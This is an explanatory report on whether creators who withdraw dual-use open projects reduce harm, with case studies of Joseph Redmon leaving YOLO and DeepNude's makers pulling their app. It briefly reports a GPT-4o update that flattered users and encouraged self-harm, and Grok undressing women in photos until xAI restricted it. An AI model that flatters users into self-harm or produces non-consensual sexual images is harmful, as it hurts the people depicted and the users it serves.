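# Withdrawing from a dual-use open project: does it reduce harm or pass the project to someone else?

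## Withdrawal, successors and how to count the harm avoided

Some software, datasets and AI models are dual use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. A face-swapping program, for example, can help a film studio but can also be used to make pornography of a woman without her consent. Creators who publish such work openly sometimes regret how people use it, and a few withdraw. In this report, withdrawal means that a creator responds to misuse by stopping work on the project, archiving, deleting or restricting it, or leaving the organisation behind it.

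Suppose a volunteer who runs a free face-swapping tool finds out that people are misusing it and quits. Everyone who downloaded the code still has it, and any of them may change it and publish the result. If nobody does, the tool slowly stops working as the software around it changes, and quitting has helped the people it was being misused against. If someone who cares less about misuse than the volunteer did takes over within a week, quitting may have hurt them.

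### What an open release gives away

Software is open source when its licence, the legal text that sets out what others may do with it, lets anyone run, study, change and share the code for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's widely used definition has ten criteria, one of which rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor". A licence that barred use for surveillance would therefore not meet the definition.

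An author also cannot take the permission back later. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) reviews the common licences. The short ones, MIT and BSD, have no clause on revocation. The Apache licence ends a user's patent rights if that user brings a patent suit over the licensed material, and version 3 of the GPL ends the rights of a user who breaks its terms and does not fix the breach in time. None of these licences gives an author a remedy against a law-abiding user whose activities the author dislikes. An author can set stricter terms for the next version, but the old version stays available on the old terms. In April 2024, Microsoft published a language model, WizardLM-2, under an Apache licence, then promptly deleted it because the company had skipped the toxicity testing. By then people had downloaded the model and were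 sharing copies, as the licence allowed.

Gagnon and colleagues propose "Modifiable" licences, under which a contributor acting in good faith could ban a newly discovered use, or revoke the licence for everyone, after giving users time to comply (30 days in their example). They accept that some users would avoid software on such terms and that a revocation would probably not reach every copy downstream. Better drafting would also do little to stop the worst users, since someone who makes illegal images with a tool is unlikely to stop because its licence has changed.

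For AI models the equivalent step is to release open weights, which means publishing a trained model's numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models open source, although Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most come without their training pipeline or data. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

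A company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that a developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Safeguards inside a downloaded model are weak protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can remove them much more easily from open weights than from a closed model, though many lack the skill or incentive to try.

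### What a successor takes over

A project whose code can be copied still needs people to run it. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept changes to a software project and set its rules. A fork is a copy of the project's code that other people develop separately, and they can make it better or worse. A re-upload is a copy of deleted code, weights or data that someone else posts again, which keeps an old version in circulation. A successor is whoever takes over the development or distribution of withdrawn work, or builds its replacement. The successor gains stewardship, which is control over a project's development, safeguards, licence and permitted uses.

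The leaders of an open project can discourage harmful uses in ways that are not part of the code, and a fork does not inherit these. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven members of an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The project had already changed hands. An anonymous Reddit user posted the original algorithm, the first leader copied it to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GPL. Those later leaders believed that they could not legally stop anyone from making pornography with the program, so they published a statement against such uses, refused technical support to people who wanted it for them, and banned those who asked.

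### Five kinds of withdrawal

A creator who stops working on a project withdraws only their future labour. The project stays in place, often with no notice that they have left, and other maintainers keep their authority. The creator has some say in who comes next only if they hand the project over when they leave rather than going silent.

According to GitHub's *Archiving repositories*, archiving a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history) makes it read-only and adds a notice that nobody actively maintains it. The owner must unarchive it before adding collaborators, so a successor cannot simply take over the project at its original address. Anyone can still fork the project, and the owner can undo the archiving at any time.

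Deletion removes the original address and the material hosted there, such as the instructions and discussion threads. This is a real obstacle to newcomers but hardly affects people who already have a copy. On GitHub, deletion also automatically produces a successor. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, when an owner deletes a public repository, the oldest active public fork becomes the new "upstream", the version to which people working on the other forks send their proposed changes. This happens regardless of who runs that fork or which safeguards it has. Some of the deepfake developers thought deletion would backfire. One remembered that after GitHub took down a tool used by music pirates, its code spread widely.

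Restricting access can limit what people obtain later, but it does not affect copies they already have. A creator can make a repository private, ask applicants to identify themselves, or offer a model only through a hosted service, where the creator can filter every request. But if the owner of a public repository makes it private, its public forks stay public in a separate network.

When someone leaves an organisation, the employer keeps the code, weights and data, and can give the work to someone else. The person who leaves takes their labour and knowledge with them, but gives up any influence they had over releases and safeguards. Employees of a frontier AI lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) can usually withdraw only in this way, because the models are not theirs to archive or delete.

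### An accounting for the cases

A common scale helps in comparing withdrawals as different as these. The formula below is a bookkeeping device made for that purpose, and no study has tested it:

harm avoided = harm from the leaver's future contribution × (1 − replacement share) + signal effect − lost restraint

The first term includes only the future contribution, because withdrawing does not remove copies already in use. The replacement share is the fraction of that contribution that others would supply anyway, from 0 to 1. The idea comes from the ethics of career choice, but the same arithmetic applies to harm. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the next candidate would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week and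 her replacement share is 0.9.

Most of the deepfake developers would have put their own share close to 1. Many told Widder and colleagues that halting their work would only "delay" the technology, because several other programs did the same job. They may be right about the other programs, but they were explaining why they had not stopped, and a delay would help anyone who would have been a victim in the meantime. One developer said that even a restriction that a good programmer could remove "would stop a lot of people", because most people who want abusive images have no interest in how the software works.

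There are also general reasons to expect a share below 1. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having made the argument look simpler than it is. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The person who would take the job is often much better at it than the runner-up, and a runner-up who takes it leaves other work undone. Even a share of one half leaves a lot of responsibility, since "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The share probably varies more in volunteer projects than in paid jobs, because no employer has to fill the vacancy and several people can fill it at once.

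The signal effect is the change in other people's behaviour, rules or laws caused by news of a withdrawal. It can be negative if the news mainly advertises the tool. Widder and colleagues recorded a case where outside disapproval had a positive effect. Google had dropped the deepfake project from its search results and GitHub had put it behind a login wall. One leader said that the project made its public statements on ethics in response, and that GitHub required a code of conduct before it would lift the wall. The pressure came from companies, not a departing colleague, so the case shows only that people who run such projects can respond to a signal.

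Lost restraint is the extra harm that results when a successor drops safeguards that the person who left had enforced. MacAskill discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, hears that if he refuses a job developing them, it will go to a man who will pursue the work with far greater zeal. A deepfake developer similarly worried that if he added filters to his program, users would move to a fork with no ethical guidelines or moderation. The extra harm depends on how well the safeguard worked, so it is small if anyone could already remove the filter in five minutes.

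The formula counts only harm. A withdrawal that slows abusers also slows the artists and researchers who use the same tool, and a full count would subtract what they lose. The formula also doesn't address whether a person should take part in something harmful at all. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse the job whatever his replacement would do, and 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about shooting someone a hitman is about to shoot anyway.

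### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a maintainer is about to publish an improvement that would lead to 200 additional misuses a month, but she quits instead. Four months later a successor takes over and publishes the same improvement, so the delay has prevented 4 × 200 = 800 misuses. But the successor also removes a filter she had kept in the program, which adds 100 misuses a month. Eight months after the takeover, the missing filter has led to 8 × 100 = 800 misuses, which cancels the benefit of the delay.

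| Months since she quit | Harm her improvement would have done | Replacement share | Avoided through delay | Lost restraint | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 | +800 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1/2 | 800 | 400 | +400 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 2/3 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 24 | 4,800 | 5/6 | 800 | 2,000 | −1,200 |

The replacement share climbs towards 1 as the months pass, but the 800 misuses avoided do not shrink. Withdrawal can therefore have a real benefit even if someone else would have done the work eventually. However, the benefit comes only once, while the harm from lost restraint accumulates for as long as people use the successor's version. A signal effect can offset this harm. Suppose the publicity led a hosting site to tighten its rules, which prevented 50 misuses a month from the takeover onwards. The gain would then last sixteen months instead of eight. If the tighter rules prevented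 100 misuses a month, the gain would never run out.

### What to check, and the comparison nobody can observe

Four outcomes matter in each case: how long it took for a successor to appear, which safeguards existed before and after, how much people used the work, and whether norms or laws changed. These can conflict. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of police seizing websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline by flooding it with traffic. In December 2022 the FBI took 49 web domains belonging to 48 of the largest services. Over half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day. The operation therefore failed to prevent quick replacement, but the sites that came back at new addresses had 80–90% less traffic, and some operators left the business. The worldwide volume of attacks also fell by 20–40%,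 though for six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect. Unlike the police, a departing maintainer cannot arrest anyone, so these figures are a poor forecast for open-source projects. They do show that a successor can appear quickly without fully replacing the original.

Estimating what would have happened without the withdrawal is harder than any of these measurements. Suppose a tool accounts for 1,000 misuses a month when its maintainer leaves and 1,500 a year later. If the figure would have reached 1,900 had he stayed, his departure was preventing 400 misuses a month by then. If it would have reached 1,300, his departure was adding 200 a month. The observed rise is the same in both cases, and it should be expected anyway because creators tend to quit when misuse is already growing. A fall would prove as little, since the users may have moved to a rival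 tool.

A comparison group can sometimes indicate what would have happened without an intervention. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign in which the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. This difference suggests that the advertisements had an effect, which would not have been apparent from the British figures alone.

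Open projects seldom allow a clean count of the harm avoided. Once weights are public, Tse and colleagues note, their developer can no longer observe what people do with them. A maintainer who leaves also loses accidental evidence, such as the user crash reports from which one deepfake developer sometimes learned of pornographic uses. Counts of known misuse may also rise simply because a well-publicised resignation prompted journalists to look for it. The remaining evidence is more modest, such as the trend before the withdrawal, what happened to a similar tool whose creator stayed, and the dates on a successor's work, which show whether it began before the maintainer left. Safeguards are the easiest to check when the code is public, because anyone can compare the maintainer's last version with the successor's first and see whether the filter is still there.

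## YOLO: the author of an object detector stops work

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in images, as a graduate student at the University of Washington. He released the code for free, came to regret some of its uses, and stopped working on it, but the code stayed public. The dates and licences of later versions show how soon other people took over the work and whether they set stricter or looser terms.

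### What YOLO does

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in a picture and labels it, for instance as a person or a car. An earlier detector, R-CNN, first picked out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, then ran a classifier on each, taking more than 40 seconds per picture. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass of one neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples.

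The program resizes the picture to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. For each cell, the network predicts two boxes. Five numbers describe each box: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for the network's confidence that the box fits an object. The network also gives each cell a probability for each of 20 kinds of object. It produces all of these numbers at once, 30 per cell and 1,470 for the picture. The program then multiplies each box's confidence by the probabilities for its cell. If a box has a confidence of 0.8 and its cell has a probability of 0.9 for "dog", the box scores 0.72 as a dog. Of the 98 boxes, the program discards those with low scores and those that nearly duplicate another.

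YOLO ran at 45 pictures a second on one graphics card, and a smaller version reached 155. R-CNN would have needed 20 minutes to process one second of ordinary video (30 frames). YOLO was less accurate than the best slow detectors and often missed small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. But a detector that keeps up with a live camera can help steer a car, follow a vehicle from a drone, or monitor a street unattended. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists video surveillance among YOLO's main uses, alongside autonomous driving, robotics and augmented reality. All these uses depend on the same speed, so Redmon could not have made the program useless for drones while keeping it useful for driverless cars.

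### Three warnings

The third version came out in April 2018 with a humorous technical report. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) reported in *YOLOv3* that it could process an image in 22 milliseconds, three times as fast as a rival of similar accuracy. It was also better at detecting small objects, which matters for aerial cameras.

Redmon and Farhadi ended the report by asking, "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" Many of the people doing this research worked at Google and Facebook, and they feared that such companies would use the technology to harvest and sell personal data. The other big funder of the field was the military, which had killed many people with new technology before. A footnote disclosed funding from the US Office of Naval Research and Google. Redmon and Farhadi hoped that most people would use detectors for harmless things, like counting zebras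 in a national park, but wrote that researchers had a responsibility to consider the harm their work might do and to look for ways to reduce it.

Redmon returned to the subject that year in a TEDx talk, *Computers can see. Now what?* (2018), where he discussed the military's interest in computer vision for drone warfare. He told the audience he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets, according to *Code No Evil*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This account of the army's use is Redmon's own. In November 2019 he discussed potentially lethal uses of his work on the Raw Data podcast, in the episode *Training Computers to See* (2019).

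### The statement of February 2020

In February 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced that authors would have to add a section on the broader impact of their work on society, good and bad. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* describes the argument that followed on Twitter. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, thought writing the section might make some authors reconsider submitting a paper at all. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, asked her for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for this reason.

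In a tweet dated 20 February 2020, Redmon wrote that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he had seen the impact it was having. He said he had enjoyed the research, but its military uses and the threat to privacy "eventually became impossible to ignore". The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces the tweet.

Redmon had already left AI research when he announced his exit. On his website, he says he left after YOLOv3, and he lists no publications between 2018 and 2026. His exit therefore began between April 2018 and February 2020, and the starting date chosen greatly affects how quickly his successors seem to have appeared.

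One of several objections came from Grosse, who argued that predicting AI's effects on society is difficult and takes expertise, so specialists should do it rather than each paper's authors. Redmon called this "a really bad argument", since it excused researchers from thinking about their work on the grounds that this was hard and someone else could do it. Both had a point. A graduate student is unlikely to be good at forecasting how armies will use a detector, but Redmon did not need a forecast, because he believed that the army was already using his.

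Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, said that Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness instead of leaving. *Code No Evil* made a similar case for shaping the field from within. But Redmon had already raised the issue in a paper, a talk and a podcast. He could still speak after leaving, and journalists covered his statement because he had given something up. The stronger objection is that he gave up the power to decide which features to build into YOLO and on what terms to release them. Other critics suggested that he keep working, but only in a field such as medical imaging.

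The Decoder wrote that Redmon's departure would certainly not hold back AI research, but his argument did not depend on that. He believed that facial recognition had more downside than upside, and that nobody would develop it if enough researchers thought about the risks. One person's exit cannot test that claim, because it concerns what would happen if many people refused. To achieve what he wanted, his exit had to lead many other researchers to refuse too.

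### The succession

In April 2020, two months after the tweet, Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao published the first successor, *YOLOv4*. On COCO, a standard set of test photographs, it scored 43.5 out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, compared with 33.0 for YOLOv3 on pictures of the same size.

Work of this kind takes longer than two months. Bochkovskiy forked Redmon's code in December 2016, more than three years before the tweet, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The YOLOv4 paper also thanks Glenn Jocher for several ideas, including a way of combining training images, and links to his company's YOLOv3 repository. At least two groups were therefore already developing YOLO before Redmon announced that he had quit.

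Jocher's company, Ultralytics, became the main successor. By mid-June 2020 it had released a program it called YOLOv5. Clark (2020) reported in *Import AI 201* that critics disputed whether it deserved the name because they thought its performance tests and marketing were misleading. He compared Redmon to the narrator of *Fight Club*, who renounces the clubs he founded and finds that other people are still running them.

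Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, trace the versions since then, and Ultralytics names several of their developers in its documentation.

| Version | Released | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | 2015, 2016, 2018 | Redmon and colleagues |
| YOLOv4 | April 2020 | Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv6 | 2022 | Meituan, a Chinese delivery company |
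| YOLOv7 | 2022 | Researchers outside Ultralytics |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv9 | 2024 | Researchers outside Ultralytics |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | Tsinghua University |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv12, YOLOv13 | 2025 | Researchers outside Ultralytics |
| YOLO26 | January 2026 | Ultralytics |

Redmon's three versions have had eleven numbered successors from several unconnected groups. The largest YOLO26 model scores 57.5 on COCO (Kalfaoglu, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026), and one change to its training was meant to improve the detection of small objects. Ultralytics has also presented YOLO27 but had not released it as of November 2026. In December 2026 the company launched its first vision-language models, which work with text as well as images. It advertises that they label pictures 12 times faster than leading frontier models (IT Business Net, *Ultralytics Launches Its Own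 Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

Redmon's last version, YOLOv3, also remains in use. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review written six years after YOLOv3's release, described it as still the most popular version in the series, and Ultralytics still supports it for older projects. Darknet, the software on which Redmon built YOLO, has new maintainers. Redmon's website still describes him as its maintainer, but the Darknet/YOLO project, which the company Hank.ai has sponsored since 2023, tells users that his repository and Bochkovskiy's are no longer supported and that they should move to the new one.

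### Licences, money and military customers

Redmon had put almost no conditions on his code, and he did not use its licence to prevent the harm he wrote about. A copy of YOLOv2 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes the *Do What The Fuck You Want To Public License* (Hocevar, 2004), whose only term is that people may do what they want. An army could use such code without asking, paying or telling anyone.

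Ultralytics offers two licences. The free one is the AGPL, a stricter variant of the GPL. As Ultralytics interprets it, anyone who uses YOLO under the AGPL must publish the source code of their entire project, even if they trained the model themselves or use it only inside their own company. Anyone who doesn't want to do this needs a paid Enterprise licence.

This arrangement gives the company a check on military use that Redmon never had. An army is unlikely to publish the source code of its targeting software, so if it obeys the licence, it has to buy a commercial licence from Ultralytics. Ultralytics's Responsible Use Policy bans surveillance and facial recognition "used for repression or unlawful targeting", as well as surveillance without consent. It does not ban military work, but the company reviews military and defence applications, police systems that identify or track people, and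 large-scale surveillance before it signs a contract. It also refuses commercial customers in countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The policy is much weaker for people who use the free version. Ultralytics claims the right to end their licence if they violate the policy, but the AGPL's terms don't ban military use or surveillance, so a court might not uphold that claim. The company would also have to identify the violators, and anyone can download the models without stating a purpose. A customer who fails the review can also still use Redmon's old code, which nobody can withdraw.

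However, Ultralytics reviews its own sales and has a financial reason to approve them. Redmon had funding from a navy grant and Google but nothing to sell. Ultralytics raised $30 million from investors in September 2025, when it said that people used its models 2 billion times a day. It sells YOLO for perimeter monitoring, threat detection and licence-plate recognition. In June 2026 it released tracking software that can recognise the same person or object again on a different camera. Its published plans include security and drone models for Enterprise customers only, and it expects to add a facial recognition model, YOLO-Face, in 2027. Some of these products have ordinary uses, such as protecting a warehouse, but facial recognition is the technology that Redmon singled out as doing more harm than good.

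### Redmon's return

Redmon has since gone back to computer vision. He is a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, where he works on models that analyse images and other observations of the Earth. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) introduced the first of these models in November 2025, in four sizes from about 1.4 million to 300 million parameters. He has a 2026 conference paper on the project, and Ai2 released version 1.3 in October 2026. According to The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, the models are for governments, charities and communities that would not otherwise have access to such AI.

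Redmon has not dropped his objections. In 2026 he gave a talk at a workshop called AI for Peace, based on what he had read and thought since leaving. His new job resembles what some critics recommended in 2020, when they told him to keep doing research but choose a harmless application. Choosing the application is only a partial safeguard, because armies are interested in satellite images too. Still, his current project is aimed at environmental and humanitarian groups, whereas YOLO was a general-purpose detector for anyone who wanted one.

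The years away also meant lost work that the accounting formula doesn't count. A researcher who could build YOLO could probably have built useful tools for conservation or medicine between 2018 and 2025.

### How much harm the exit avoided

Others released YOLOv4 two months after Redmon's tweet and two years after YOLOv3, his last release. The two-year figure overstates the delay because his three versions, released between June 2015 and April 2018, were already an average of 17 months apart. At that pace, a fourth would have appeared around September 2019, about seven months before YOLOv4 did. This is a rough guess from two intervals, and he might have slowed down anyway, since he joked in the YOLOv3 report that he had not done much research that year.

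Seven months without an official update would have hindered armies and surveillance firms very little, because they still had YOLOv3, Bochkovskiy's fork and rival detectors, some of which were slower but more accurate. After April 2020, other developers replaced nearly all of the work lost to the withdrawal.

A signal effect is harder to find. Redmon's tweet was a response to the NeurIPS rule, so it did not prompt the rule, although the two appear in the same news stories. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law. Clark covered these decisions in the same newsletter as YOLOv5 and did not connect them with Redmon. He credited the political climate that summer and research on racial and gender bias in commercial systems,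 and traced the change in mood to Google employees' protest over the analysis of drone video. Some researchers may have changed course after reading about Redmon, but the developers of YOLO did not.

His exit removed no safeguard, because his licence had none, and Ultralytics' written rules are stricter than anything he imposed. He did give up influence over later versions. If he had stayed in charge of the best-known version, he could have refused to add facial recognition or released new versions on tighter terms, and users who objected would have had to go elsewhere. Many would have done so easily, because many groups could build a detector. His leaving therefore probably removed little restraint, though the loss could grow if Ultralytics makes face recognition as easy to install as YOLO. On the evidence so far, his exit prevented little harm and probably caused little.

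## DeepNude: an app taken down by its makers

Redmon could not recall YOLO because he had given it away almost without conditions. The makers of DeepNude, an app that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude, started with more control. They sold it commercially, kept the source code secret and forbade anyone else to distribute it. They took it down within days of its launch, but other people turned it into an open project.

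### Five days in June 2019

A small anonymous team, whose spokesman called himself Alberto, opened the DeepNude website on 23 June 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the cybersecurity company Deeptrace, states that the free version covered each picture with a large watermark. A $50 version left only a small mark labelling it as fake. The makers later said they had been selling a few copies a month for some time, so the app may be older than the website.

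On 26 June the news site Motherboard exposed the app in an article by Cole (2019), *This horrifying app undresses a photo of any woman*. The makers counted 545,162 visits to the website and 95,464 active users that month, and Ajder and colleagues think most of this traffic came in the 24 hours after the article appeared. The servers failed, and at first the makers blamed only the traffic and told users that the servers needed "reinforcement" (The News Minute, *DeepNude app, which created fake nude pics of women, pulled down*).

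On 27 June they gave up the app altogether. In a statement that The Quint reproduced, they wrote that if 500,000 people used it, "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". They expected copies to circulate but did not want "to be the ones who sell it". They promised to release no more versions and, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, to refund buyers. Earlier that day Alberto had told The Verge that someone else would soon make such an app if he didn't, and that the team would quit if they saw people misusing it.

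Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who led a campaign group against non-consensual pornography, was glad the app had gone but thought the explanation made no sense. In a tweet quoted by DIGIT, she pointed out that abuse was the app's intended use. Her objection is serious, because an app that only undresses women barely counts as dual use. Between 23 and 27 June, the only thing that had changed about the app was how many people knew about it.

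### How a closed product became open

The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reported that by 2 July hundreds of users were sharing cracked copies of the paid version. The makers had switched off a server that new installations needed, but the pirated copies came complete. Programmers had fixed bugs and removed the "fake" label. One group offering the app on the chat service Discord had more than 20,000 members. Other programmers had reverse-engineered the source code and were posting their results on GitHub.

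All of this broke the makers' terms, whereas the people who shared WizardLM-2 after Microsoft deleted it acted within its licence. But DeepNude's makers were anonymous and had publicly disowned the app, so they were unlikely to sue, and the breach made little practical difference.

DeepNude's makers may even have helped people copy the app. Harin (2019) wrote in *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women* that the team uploaded the app's core algorithm to GitHub after the shutdown. The evidence is thin. Motherboard described a repository that held only the core algorithm but did not say who owned it.

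GitHub removed several of these repositories in July 2019 under its rule against sexually obscene content. It told Motherboard that it acts on abuse reports and does not search for such material. In October, Quartz's *Deepfake videos feature mostly porn according to new study from Deeptrace Labs* noted that versions still seemed to be on GitHub. Almost five years after the removals, GitHub proposed a rule specifically for such tools. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) promised to distinguish harmful misuse from legitimate dual use.

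### The sale

The makers put DeepNude up for sale on an online business marketplace on 19 July 2019, three weeks after writing that they didn't want to make money this way. Ajder and colleagues report that an anonymous buyer paid $30,000 for it, as much as 600 sales of the paid version would have brought in.

Unlike Redmon, DeepNude's makers could still withhold the original source code. They could have deleted it, but instead they sold the project to a stranger, apparently without conditions. The sale probably did little to increase the supply, because cracked copies were already free. But it means the makers only stopped distributing the app themselves, and it makes their stated reason for doing so hard to believe.

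### The Telegram bot

The best-documented successor launched on 11 July 2019, two weeks after the makers' exit and before the sale. It was a bot, an automated account on the messaging service Telegram, that returned a fake nude when a user sent it a photo. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, described it in a second report, *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020). The bot probably ran on an open-source version of DeepNude. The original app had required a computer, and removing its large watermark cost $50. The bot was free and worked on a phone, and users could pay a small sum to remove its watermark.

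By the end of July 2020, users had posted 104,852 of these pictures in two public channels, about three times as many as three months earlier. Sensity used this number to estimate how many women had been targeted. The count may include some women more than once, but it leaves out pictures that users kept private or sent directly to someone. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* reported that users had uploaded photos of over 680,000 women to the bot. In a poll of the bot's users, 70% said they used it on private individuals and 16% on celebrities.

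Sensity told Telegram what it had found and had no reply by the time it published. Italy's data protection authority then opened an investigation into Telegram, according to a summary by Patrini (2020).

### The size of the market

"Nudify" services are now an industry, which the publication Indicator estimated in July 2025 might be worth up to $36 million a year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) gives the newest full count of sites and cites an earlier one by the research company Graphika. Two other counts cover only ten leading sites each. Indicator published one in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation made the other, which is reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

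| Period | Sites | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 providers | Over 24 million unique visitors | Graphika |
| October 2025 | 10 leading sites | Over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 most popular of 181 | 161 million visits, about 54 million a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
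| October 2026 | 10 leading sites | Over 38 million visits | Agora, in NewsIreland.EU |

These rows do not form a trend. The jump from 10 million to 54 million monthly visits mostly reflects different lists of sites, since the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also counted face-swapping and image-editing sites that lacked safeguards. For the same reason, the lower figure for October 2026 does not show that the market has shrunk. Only Indicator published its own comparison over time, in which visits to ten sites rose 4% in the six months to October 2025.

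The victims have changed too. In 2019, Ajder and colleagues found that 99% of the people in deepfake pornography videos worked in entertainment. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake sexual images on one board of the forum 4chan, found that 56% of the targets were not celebrities.

### Bans by platforms

Apple and Google have made nudify apps harder to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found them when it searched both companies' app stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. That month Indicator reported that the two companies had removed 43 apps it had flagged. Advertising has been harder to stop. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025.

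Stricter rules at app stores, search engines and social networks can affect only part of the traffic. For the ten most popular sites, 25% of visits came from unpaid search results and under 4% from social media, while more than half came from people who went directly to the site. Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, found that today's bots have backup websites and outside suppliers that keep the business running when Telegram removes a bot.

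The clearest measured fall followed restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users of the social network X had been asking it to undress women in photos. In January 2026 xAI limited the feature to paying users and then added safeguards. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. It counted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Press attention was fading over the same weeks, so the safeguards may not explain the whole fall. But xAI hosted Grok itself, so unlike DeepNude's makers, it could change the tool for every user at once.

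### Lawsuits and laws

Victims have also gone to court. In November 2025, Indicator interviewed the lawyer for a teenager suing a nudify service. Lakatos and Mantzarlis studied 85 such sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (July 2025). They found that moderation, legal action and regulation had closed some of them, but the industry as a whole had adapted.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a report. The act targets publication rather than the tools used to make the images. MrDeepfakes, the largest deepfake pornography site, shut down on 5 May because a service provider had dropped it. The House of Representatives had passed the bill a week earlier.

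Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened next on three other sites. For each site's deepfake section, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections, chosen to match the deepfake section's activity before the bill passed. If the law and the shutdown had deterred people, activity should have fallen below the comparison. Instead it rose above it:

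- On 4chan's request board, users wrote about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for fake sexual images.
- On a large forum that the researchers did not name, there were 737 extra posts and 111 extra contributors a week.
- A third site had 103 extra posts a week in its AI-generated section, but no significant change in two related sections.

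MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so users moving from it probably don't explain the whole increase. The study also doesn't show that the law backfired, because the rise on the unnamed forum began in March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan had been offline for much of the fortnight before the vote. The researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking material down, so the study measured responses to news of a law and a shutdown, not to enforcement.

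The EU went further and banned the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited selling, deploying or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers may still offer image generators that have adequate safeguards against such use, according to Kitson (2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

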